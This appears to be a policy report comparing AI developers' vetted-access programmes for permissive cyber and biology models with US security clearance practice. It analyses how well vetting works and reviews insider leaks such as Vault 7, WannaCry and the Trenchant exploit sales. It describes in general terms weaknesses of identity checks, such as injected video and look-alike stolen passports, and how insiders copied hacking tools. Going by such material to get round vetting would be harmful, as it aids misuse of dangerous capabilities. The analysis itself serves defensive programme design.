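In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how many defenders to admit. Anthropic began with a few dozen organisations it had chosen. A week later OpenAI announced that it would expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones.

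Anthropic, which was still waiting for better safeguards, planned to reach many more organisations later by expanding its verification programme.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's thousands of users with the about 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview. The difference is smaller than it looks, because most of OpenAI's new users were to get existing models with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so both companies were more cautious with their most permissive model.

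By December the positions had partly reversed. An independent researcher could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which offers Mythos 5.2 with reduced cyber safeguards and has a target decision time of two days. At OpenAI, the same researcher could apply only for Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's published evidence lists are also closer to OpenAI's ideal of objective criteria than OpenAI's own rules are. Among other things, OpenAI weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a judgement that a rejected applicant would find hard to dispute.

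Any restriction, including a narrow initial release, becomes harder to justify as comparable models appear. Anthropic's choice was reasonable in April by that standard, but it would be hard to defend for a model that only matched its competitors.

### A twelve-person firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm employs ten testers, a director and an office manager. It has been in business for two years and has no accreditation. One tester has a personal CVE credit, but it does not count because the credential must be in the firm's name.

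The firm needs Red Team Access, since Defense Access does not cover penetration testing. The director, who administers the firm's Claude account, applies for everyone. Red Team Access is available only to organisations that use Claude through the API or an Enterprise plan, so a firm on the cheaper Team plan would have to switch. The director verifies their own identity and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number.

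Because the firm is small and has no recognised credential, it must then supply the four pieces of evidence listed above. It can link to its website and the public records of two testers' certifications, and upload a redacted copy of a client's test report. The director must also attest to the security measures. If testers use their own laptops, the firm has to bring them under its control before it can truthfully sign. It also has to run background checks.

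Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns of delays. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits. Anthropic is unlikely to place it in Specialized Access, even if one client is a bank. To qualify, the firm would have to show both that it has authority to test systems such as those for interbank transfers and that Red Team Access does not allow the work.

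Two months later the firm hires another tester. The firm is still within the limit of 75 users, and its director can add the new tester without applying again. The tester must belong to the team named in the application and meet the same security requirements, and the firm carries out the background check itself. If the firm subcontracts work to an outside testing firm, Anthropic wants that subcontractor to make its own application.

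Approval at any tier covers only "internal use", which means work on a firm's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent hunting for flaws under a bug bounty programme. A penetration-testing firm's main business is attacking other people's systems, so it needs a second approval for external use, which it can apply for only after receiving the first.

The director would register the work as a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished reports that staff have reviewed. Clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. The application describes how the service runs and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, so if it met both targets, the firm could start client work roughly three weeks after first applying. Each additional service needs its own approval,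 and serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

The second approval is useful because Anthropic has vetted the firm but not its clients. However, applying twice in sequence makes little sense for a firm that only does client work. Anthropic already accepts a client reference as evidence in the first application, and it could review the client service at the same time.

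OpenAI's rules would cause the firm a similar problem. Daybreak permits testing of systems that the user has explicit authority to test, but its onboarding guide limits it to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which would rule out testing a client's network. The firm would have to use OpenAI's separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported its launch in June for security vendors that use OpenAI's models in products and services for customers.

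### Biology programmes

In biology, OpenAI asks applicants to prepare for misuse by their own staff. It has one scheme for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life-sciences research. The first is open to organisations whose research purpose fits their mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has them attest, by ticking boxes, that they have three things:

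- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person responsible for monitoring and responding to insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme.

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. False information on the form is a material breach of contract. The organisation also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the organisation's credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim.

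These duties go further than Anthropic's cyber rules, which ask some teams to name their leader and require a security contact for client work. The extra caution makes sense in biology, where a single employee with access could do harm that no software patch would repair. Naming a person also gives OpenAI someone to call about a suspicious request. But the published terms don't require the monitor to be someone other than a user, so a small biotechnology company may give the title to its laboratory manager, who might also be the programme's heaviest user.

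OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 to selected business customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) listed the initial criteria as work to improve human health, legitimate research, and strong security and governance.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday tasks, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and is monitored more strictly than Research, which supports frontier work. Organisations need a further review to move from Discovery to Research, and only a limited set of those in Research can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. API access requires separate approval. Both tiers are for internal work only. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI also pays for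 access by trusted developers who build defences against biological threats.

A staff member can apply for GPT-Rosalind on an organisation's behalf, but a verified owner or administrator has to accept the terms and authorise activation. At American universities that have no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the head of a laboratory applies through an academic plan and controls who in the lab gets access. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university.

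Anthropic's equivalent for life scientists is newer. In August 2026 the company was still blocking professional biology and drug-development questions on its Fable models, and had just enrolled the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* named it the Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, though in September only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply. Its announcements explain the programme's purpose but not what evidence a scientist must supply, so applicants can't judge their chances the way a penetration-testing firm can.

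### Counterparts in clearance practice

Most of these requirements resemble something in the US clearance system, but developers usually leave more of the work to the applicant.

| Requirement | Closest clearance practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an organisation, which then adds its staff | Clearing a company, which then requests clearances for its staff | The government decides on each employee; the AI customer chooses its own users |
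| Named team and a limit on users | Small access lists for special access programmes | Anthropic asks in-house teams for a leader and approximate headcount, not a list of every member |
| Separate approvals for cyber and biology | Compartments | Very similar |
| Approved types of work | Need to know | Approval covers a category of work rather than a specific task |
| Named insider-threat lead | A senior official for insider threats at each cleared company | The government also clears the official |
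| Notice of a breach within 24 hours | Duty to report lost or compromised secrets | The duty comes from a contract rather than from federal rules |

Like the federal rule against stockpiling cleared employees, the user limits discourage a company from enrolling people just because they might need access one day. Anthropic advises customers to reserve the higher tiers for people whose work requires them and to give no access to staff outside security-related work. Customers on its Team plan cannot follow this advice, because Defense Access applies to every user on the plan, including accountants as well as security engineers.

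Sponsorship is weaker in the AI programmes than in security clearances. A clearance sponsor confirms that a real job requires the access, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI let organisations, and in cybersecurity also individuals, apply on their own behalf. For a small testing firm, a contract or client reference partly substitutes for a sponsor. The academic route to GPT-Rosalind is closer to sponsorship because a laboratory head takes responsibility for the researchers who use it.

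Access programmes differ most from the clearance system in their reliance on self-attestation. Cleared companies in the United States inspect themselves every year, but government reviewers also examine their security. An applicant for Red Team Access attests that it runs background checks, but Anthropic's published rules do not specify how far back those checks must go or what result should exclude someone. A firm that interviews former employers and searches court records could sign the same statement as one that only confirms a home address. Developers can verify some technical measures directly. OpenAI, for example, confirms the required security setup before an organisation can use GPT-6 Cyber, but it has no comparable way to confirm that a customer's insider-threat lead ever reviews who has access.

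A false answer carries less risk in an AI access programme than in a security clearance application. Lying on a clearance form is a federal crime, whereas OpenAI's biology terms provide for suspension, termination and legal claims under the contract. These contractual penalties matter to an established company with a reputation and assets to lose, but much less to a shell company set up to obtain access once.

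## How well vetting separates safe from unsafe users

The people running an access programme need to know whether applicants are who they say they are, work where they say they do, and will misuse the capabilities they get. Calling an applicant "verified" blurs these questions, though each needs different evidence. A spy may have a genuine passport and job, while a criminal may apply with a law-abiding person's passport.

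| Check | Identity | Employer | Future misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an ID document, plus a selfie | Confirms it, if the software can spot forgeries | No evidence | No evidence |
| Hardware security key | Shows that whoever logs in has the key | No evidence | No evidence |
| Business registry | No evidence | Shows that the company exists, not who works there | No evidence |
| Confirmation by the employer | Some evidence | Confirms it, if the company is honest | Only what colleagues have noticed |
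| Criminal and terrorism records | Useful only once identity is established | No evidence | Past conduct only |
| Monitoring after admission | May reveal a stolen account | No evidence | Catches some misuse as it happens |

### Forged documents and fake faces

In a remote identity check, the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software then checks whether the document is genuine, the faces match and a live person is in front of the camera. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Anthropic verifies the documents of some Claude users through Persona, which also checks organisations for OpenAI.

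Spotting forged documents is the weakest step. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products on more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states. Nearly half the systems did no better than chance, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). Microblink sells identity software and says it did well in the test, so it benefits from publicising its rivals' failures. But the trade publication Biometric Update was just as harsh in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Its *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that accuracy in an earlier round of DHS tests varied with the document type, the issuing state and even the phone that took the picture.

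Software is better at comparing faces. Five companies met all of DHS's goals for matching selfies to documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But the median system wrongly matched people of similar demographics about 11 times as often as random pairs, which matters because someone buying a stolen passport can choose one whose owner looks like them. If a system with that ratio wrongly matched one random pair in 10,000, it would wrongly match about one demographically similar pair in 900.

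DHS also tested 18 systems for detecting fake faces, and the best let none through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The test used presentation attacks, in which someone holds a fake, such as a photo or a mask, up to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead replaces the camera's feed with synthetic video. A product could block every mask and still accept injected video, so a good score on this test is only weak evidence that it can stop deepfakes.

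DHS does not name the companies in its published results, so a developer has to ask its supplier how the supplier scored. For higher tiers, the developer could also require applicants to scan the chip in their passport. The chip carries the issuing government's digital signature, which is much harder to forge than a printed page. Even a perfect identity check cannot stop a person from verifying an account and then giving it to someone else.

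### Confirming the employer

A developer can check whether an applicant works for a company by asking one of the company's officers. The developer should find the officer's contact details independently, because an impostor could supply details they control and confirm their own employment. US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens follow a stricter procedure. A named official at the laboratory reviews and signs each worker's application, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*.

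Former employers are less helpful. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014) summarises a meeting of research administrators and security experts, where participants reported that worries about liability limit what previous employers and referees disclose, especially about applicants who are not US citizens.

### How the government judges character

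Applicants for a security clearance give fingerprints and fill in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and crimes. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for higher clearance levels, interview people who know the applicant.

An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) lists 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances, honesty and misuse of computer systems. Each guideline gives examples of what raises a concern and what eases it. Unpaid debts count against an applicant because a creditor or a foreign agent could exploit them, but they count less if the applicant lost a job and is now repaying. The adjudicator also considers how serious and recent the conduct was, and how old the applicant was at the time.

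Under the whole-person concept, no single issue automatically disqualifies an applicant. But if doubt remains, the adjudicator must decide in favour of national security. This is the reverse of the rule for documents, where doubt lowers the classification.

An AI developer cannot see most of this evidence, but it could copy the method by publishing what counts against an applicant and what would outweigh it. That would help a penetration tester who was convicted of hacking at 17 decide whether to apply.

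### From periodic to continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with a secret clearance every ten years and those with a top secret clearance every five, according to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Someone who ran up gambling debts or joined a violent group just after one investigation could go unnoticed until the next.

Continuous vetting closes much of that gap. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* explains that automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. When a check produces an alert, staff decide whether it is valid and worth investigating. They may then help the person resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

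The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of the government's background investigations. It stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Because databases miss a lot, cleared contractor staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026).

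*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DHS handled more than 500,000 alerts from the new system in one quarter, of which 92% were low-risk and 2% high-risk. Reviewing an alert took 13 days on average. DCSA's backlog of alerts needing further investigation tripled in a quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

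According to the Performance Accountability Council, continuous vetting keeps finding problems that require action and that nobody had reported. This shows that the system finds new information, but not how often it finds someone who would have betrayed a secret. The Council's quarterly progress report doesn't measure that either. Its two main indicators for managing risk are enrolment rates, and it rates progress on that goal as "Poor", mainly because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

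### The FBI's check for dangerous pathogens

The closest official parallel to a biology tier is the FBI's security risk assessment. Anyone who wants to handle federally listed pathogens or toxins, such as anthrax or ricin, must pass it. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts search criminal, immigration and terrorism records, classified FBI databases, and mental health records held by the military and veterans' departments.

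The analysts look for specific legal bars, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, unlawful immigration status and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. The law also bars citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents. Reasonable suspicion of working for a foreign power is enough to exclude someone. If the FBI finds a bar, the health or agriculture department denies access. The FBI continues to monitor approved people for new arrests.

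This decision is much simpler than granting a clearance because analysts apply fixed rules rather than assess an applicant's whole life history. Applicants can predict the result and challenge mistakes through an appeals process, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General described in its review of the programme.

By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted only 500 people, or about 0.6%. In 2024 it restricted 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Either dangerous people rarely apply or the assessments rarely catch them, and it is impossible to tell which from these figures. The government therefore also registers and inspects laboratories, and since 2012 it has required those that work with the most dangerous agents to assess and monitor their own staff.

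Developers could use a similar arrangement for BioTIER's middle set of requests, which Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. A university would confirm the scientist's work, and the government would check for legal bars, since developers have no access to FBI files. Requiring an existing pathogen approval would be too narrow, because only 8,902 people held one at the end of 2024 and many biologists with good reasons to ask about virus engineering never work with a listed pathogen.

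### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some agencies also give applicants a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while the person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used a hypothetical example to show why such a test works badly for screening. In the example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning it would rank a random liar as more deceptive than a random truthful person 90% of the time. The Council considered that more accurate than real polygraph screening.

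An agency can choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails. The Council worked out two settings:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Keep false alarms low | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive setting, 200 loyal employees fail for every spy. The less sensitive setting gives the right result for more than 99.5% of employees but passes eight of the ten spies. Overall accuracy is misleading because a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

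Real polygraphs probably do worse. The Council drew on 57 studies, all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may be able to control the responses the machine measures. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. The Energy Department, whose programme the Council assessed, later cut the number of employees subject to screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

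Berger and colleagues warned that psychological tests for known risk factors would also wrongly flag many people, because real threats are so rare. They cited a US government advisory board's view that identifying malevolent intent is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

### The same arithmetic for an access programme

Suppose 20,000 people apply to an access programme, and one in 1,000 would seriously misuse their access. Suppose also that vetting flags 80% of the bad actors and 5% of the honest applicants. It would catch 16 of the 20 bad actors but also flag 999 honest people, so only 1.6% of flagged applicants would be bad actors.

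If *s* is the share of bad actors among applicants, *d* the share of bad actors whom vetting flags, and *f* the share of honest applicants whom it flags, then:

share of flagged applicants who are bad actors = *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Bad actors caught | Bad actors missed | Honest applicants flagged | Bad actors as a share of those flagged |
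|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 4 | 999 | 1.6% |
| One applicant in 100 is a bad actor | 160 | 40 | 990 | 13.9% |
| One applicant in 10,000 is a bad actor | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Vetting flags 95% of bad actors | 19 | 1 | 999 | 1.9% |
| Vetting flags 1% of honest applicants | 16 | 4 | 200 | 7.4% |
| Vetting flags 16% of honest applicants, as in the sensitive polygraph setting | 16 | 4 | 3,197 | 0.5% |

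Catching more bad actors barely changes the chance that a flagged user is one. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% makes that chance nearly five times as high, but four bad actors still get access.

The developer should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. Suppose reviewers examine all 1,015 flagged applicants and reject 90% of the bad actors and 5% of the honest ones. They would turn away about 14 bad actors, one or two fewer than if they rejected everyone flagged, and wrongful rejections would fall from 999 to about 50. This works only if the reviewers use new evidence, such as a call to a client, because rereading the same documents would repeat the same mistakes. The National Research Council noted that polygraph screening had no accurate follow-up test of this kind.

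The share of bad actors is the hardest number to estimate. It may be higher than in a government laboratory, since criminals have an obvious reason to apply for a model that writes exploits. Randomly auditing approved users would help measure it. But even if audits never missed a bad actor, a developer would need about 3,000 audits without finding one to be 95% confident that the share was below one in 1,000.

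Tiers with few applicants are easier to vet well. If only 200 people apply for the most dangerous biology capabilities, the developer can investigate each in depth and doesn't need a crude first screen.

### When the employer vouches

Approving organisations and letting them choose their users reduces the number of applications. It also gives the developer better evidence, because an established company has a public record and a reputation to protect. But a genuine company can still employ someone who would misuse access. Anthropic's Red Team Access allows a firm to enrol up to 75 people. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse access, a firm that enrols 75 has about a 7% chance of including at least one such person. Among 200 such firms, about 14 would be expected to include one or more.

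Supervisors may notice signs that investigators don't see, such as a colleague's anger, debt or odd working hours. Berger and colleagues describe laboratories that have formed threat assessment teams, in which human resources, security and health staff work together to act on these signs.

However, employers can't search classified files or terrorist watchlists. The US government used to vet people with access to high-risk chemical plants, but its legal authority expired in July 2023. The plants then became solely responsible for identifying and managing security risks, according to Legis1, a website that summarised a government audit. In May 2026 the responsible agency was still looking for a way to fill the gap.

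Employers also have a reason to approve their own staff for access, because they need the work done. Their standards differ, and if one firm doesn't disclose that it dismissed someone, the next can enrol that person. A developer can partly fix this by requiring companies to name each user and report anyone whose access they withdraw for misconduct. If the developer also checks users' identities, it could then recognise the same person at a second company.

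### Deterrence and accountability

The calculations above leave out people who never apply because they expect to be caught. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening was likely to have some value in deterring violations, discouraging risky applicants and prompting people to admit what they had done. That value comes from people's belief in the test, whether or not it is accurate.

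There is little evidence on how well vetting works. The Council relied on field reports and indirect research, and it did not estimate how many violations screening had prevented. For AI, Forrester expects identity checks to deter hackers, but that is an analyst's prediction. It also says some users may move to providers without checks or run their own models. An attacker deterred by Anthropic's checks can download GLM-5.3 instead, so deterrence matters most for capabilities that open-weight models still lack.

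The case for vetting users to hold them accountable is stronger because it does not depend on predicting their behaviour. A developer that knows who is behind an account can link it to that person's other accounts, ban the person as well as the account, and give the police a name. Without an identity check, a banned user can return with a new email address. The benefit depends on how well the check detects forged documents, which lead investigators to the wrong person or to nobody.

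Vetting can also do harm if a developer trusts it too much. The Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other safeguards. OpenAI takes a similar risk with GPT-Rosalind by monitoring the more heavily vetted Research tier less strictly than the Discovery tier. Research users get stronger capabilities, so a bad actor among them could do more damage. Lighter monitoring would make sense only if vetting could reliably predict who will misuse the model, and neither the polygraph research nor the clearance figures show that it can.

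## Leaks by people who held clearances

Several of the most damaging leaks in US history came from people the government had investigated and cleared. The thefts most relevant to AI access programmes involved hacking tools. Many of these tools exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet patched, and they work for anyone who has a copy. An approved user of a model that writes exploits could steal and sell such tools too.

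### The CIA's Vault 7 tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. In spring 2016 an employee had copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from the network where the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its tools. The range is wide because the network did not record what its users did. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former developer at the centre, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

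The network lacked several ordinary controls. Users shared administrator passwords, could copy files to portable drives and had indefinite access to old data. Most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments, so someone who needed one could often access others. Yet the network had passed its security certification and met all of the agency's requirements. An AI customer could similarly have every security measure listed on an application form and still have a network that nobody monitors.

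The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. If the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The CIA did not coordinate its response to warning signs, and its medical, personnel and security offices sometimes failed to combine what they knew. At Schulte's trial, prosecutors showed that managers had removed his administrator rights after he abused them, but he had secretly kept a way back in. Removing his rights was sensible, but the managers did not make sure it had worked.

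The task force recommended separating the tools from one another and strictly enforcing need to know. It called the threat to the tools "exceptional", which is also the threshold for creating a special access programme. It criticised the centre for having no plan to limit the damage if its tools leaked. An AI developer could prepare such a plan more easily, because its records would show which flaws a dishonest user had worked on and therefore which software makers to warn.

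### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In summer 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts attribute to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. The group released another batch on 14 April 2017, according to the European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU (2019). Four weeks later a program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world for ransom. According to SC Magazine, WannaCry used two of the leaked tools: EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and DoublePulsar, which gave attackers a hidden way into a machine. The Justice Department blames a North Korean team for WannaCry in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

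The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. England's health service cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and hospitals in five areas sent emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a kill switch on the evening of the attack.

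The victims could have protected themselves. In March and April, the health service's technology agency had told organisations to install the relevant patches, but every infected organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. A leaked exploit can therefore do great harm even after the software maker has fixed the flaw. Leaked tools also helped to spread NotPetya, another global attack. WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

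Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. One suspect was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor arrested in August 2016 (Washington Examiner, *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents*, 2019). Martin had taken secret material home for nearly 20 years while working for at least seven companies (Justice Department, *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*). He held clearances up to Top Secret, with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. But prosecutors did not charge him with supplying the Shadow Brokers, and the judge acknowledged that there was no evidence he had meant to pass anything on (DW, *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data*, 2019).

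Nghia Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit with the same level of clearance, also kept secret files at home from 2010 to 2015. The Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* says his conduct forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives at great cost. Taking secrets home can do serious damage even if the person never intends to share them.

Some NSA tools may have reached outsiders without an insider's help. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that another hacking group was using versions of the tools at least a year before the leak. These differed from the published versions, so they may have come from a different source. The group may have seen an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from what it captured. If so, better vetting of NSA staff would not have kept the tools from the group.

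### The Trenchant executive

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, which makes hacking tools only for the US government and its allies and is owned by the defence contractor L3Harris. He had previously worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA. Prosecutors did not say in their announcements whether he held a clearance at Trenchant, but he had access to the secure network where the company kept its code.

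That network had no connection to the internet, so Williams copied code onto a portable hard drive at offices in Washington and Sydney. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) describes the scheme from court records. In April 2022 Williams used a false name to offer an exploit to a Russian broker, and signed a contract for about $240,000. A later contract promised $2 million for one tool. The broker also agreed to pay for updates, because an exploit can stop working when the software changes. Revoking access therefore limits the harm even after a theft, because a thief who still has access can keep the stolen tools working.

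In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. Around that time the company made Williams general manager, and it put him in charge of the employee investigating the leak. The investigation found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly used the internet on an isolated device. Trenchant suspended and later fired another worker, who says he was wrongly accused of stealing exploits. Zetter raises the possibility that Williams was diverting blame, but the court records do not show whether he was.

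Williams sold another tool for $500,000 in June 2025, shortly before an interview with the FBI. He confessed in August, when agents confronted him with their evidence. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he had stolen eight exploit components and cost his employer $35 million. That figure is uncertain, because Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* traces a similar estimate to Williams himself, who was describing the loss from at least two of the tools.

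According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury said the Russian broker, Operation Zero, had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams also recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says that foreign attackers probably used the exploits against many victims, but it names none.

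In a separate case, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracked one set of iPhone exploits through three groups during 2025. A surveillance company's customer used it first, then suspected Russian spies, and finally criminals operating from China. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes a press report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of the set. Nobody has shown that Williams sold it, and Google could not determine how it had spread.

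Closer vetting might have revealed some of Williams's problems. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Williams told the court he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial difficulties. But many people have such problems and never steal anything. A rule requiring a second person to approve any copying of code from the network would have been more dependable, as would an investigation of the leak by someone outside Williams's authority.

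AI developers similarly need a second contact at each company, such as its legal department, so that they can report suspicious use by the manager who applied for access.

### Earlier spies and bulk copying

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, first sold secrets to Moscow in 1979 and was still spying when the FBI arrested him in 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that he had avoided being caught because of the FBI's weak security rather than his own great skill. Hanssen searched the FBI's case database for signs that he was under suspicion, but nobody reviewed his searches. His brother-in-law, another FBI agent, had raised concerns about him in 1990, but the bureau did not follow up.

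The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test, though one might not have exposed him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while spying for Moscow from 1985 to 1994.

Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden took much more material in much less time. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 700,000 files in 2009 and 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The files included about 250,000 diplomatic cables from around the world, far more than an analyst in Iraq needed. Controls on copying to discs could have stopped her. The authorities found out when an online acquaintance reported her.

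Snowden worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he had broad access as a system administrator. The House intelligence committee estimated in 2016 that he had taken 1.5 million documents. The scale of the loss emerged only after newspapers began publishing some of the documents in June 2013.

### Warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job required a Top Secret clearance and gave him access to intelligence reports that he did not need to read. For more than a year he shared their contents on Discord, a chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023.

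The Air Force inspector general reported later that year that colleagues had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence unrelated to his work and taking notes. Supervisors told him to stop, but some people who knew about several of the incidents deliberately did not report them to security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that the leak could have ended months earlier if they had reported what they knew.

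His supervisors saw the warning signs but left his access in place. An AI developer can make reporting easier by promising a limited first response, such as a temporary suspension while it checks what happened. Colleagues may be more willing to come forward if they don't think a report will immediately end the person's career.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the bacteria. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

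There are serious doubts about the case against Ivins. The FBI traced the spores to a flask he controlled, but other scientists also had access to its contents. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found the genetic evidence consistent with that flask as the source but not conclusive. The Government Accountability Office later criticised the FBI's scientific methods. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit.

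A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which reviewed Ivins's medical records at a court's invitation, found the circumstantial case against him persuasive. It also concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have discovered it. If Ivins was guilty, the main failure was in assessing his fitness for the work. The Army missed the same history even if he was innocent and carried out no attack, so the case is better evidence of a gap in vetting than of how often vetted scientists misuse pathogens.

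### What recurs

| Case | Access | Weak or missing control | Time until discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence files | Review of database searches | About 21 years | Identities of US agents, some of whom Moscow executed |
| Manning | Shared military network | Limits on copying to discs | Months | Over 700,000 files |
| Snowden | System administrator's rights | Monitoring of administrators | About a year | An estimated 1.5 million documents |
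| Teixeira | Intelligence unit's computer systems | Reporting by colleagues | Over a year | Secret reports, including on the war in Ukraine |
| Ivins (disputed) | Anthrax stocks | Review of psychiatric history | Nearly seven years before the FBI was ready to charge him | Five deaths, if he was guilty |
| Vault 7 | Network for developing hacking tools | Compartments and activity records | About a year | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes |
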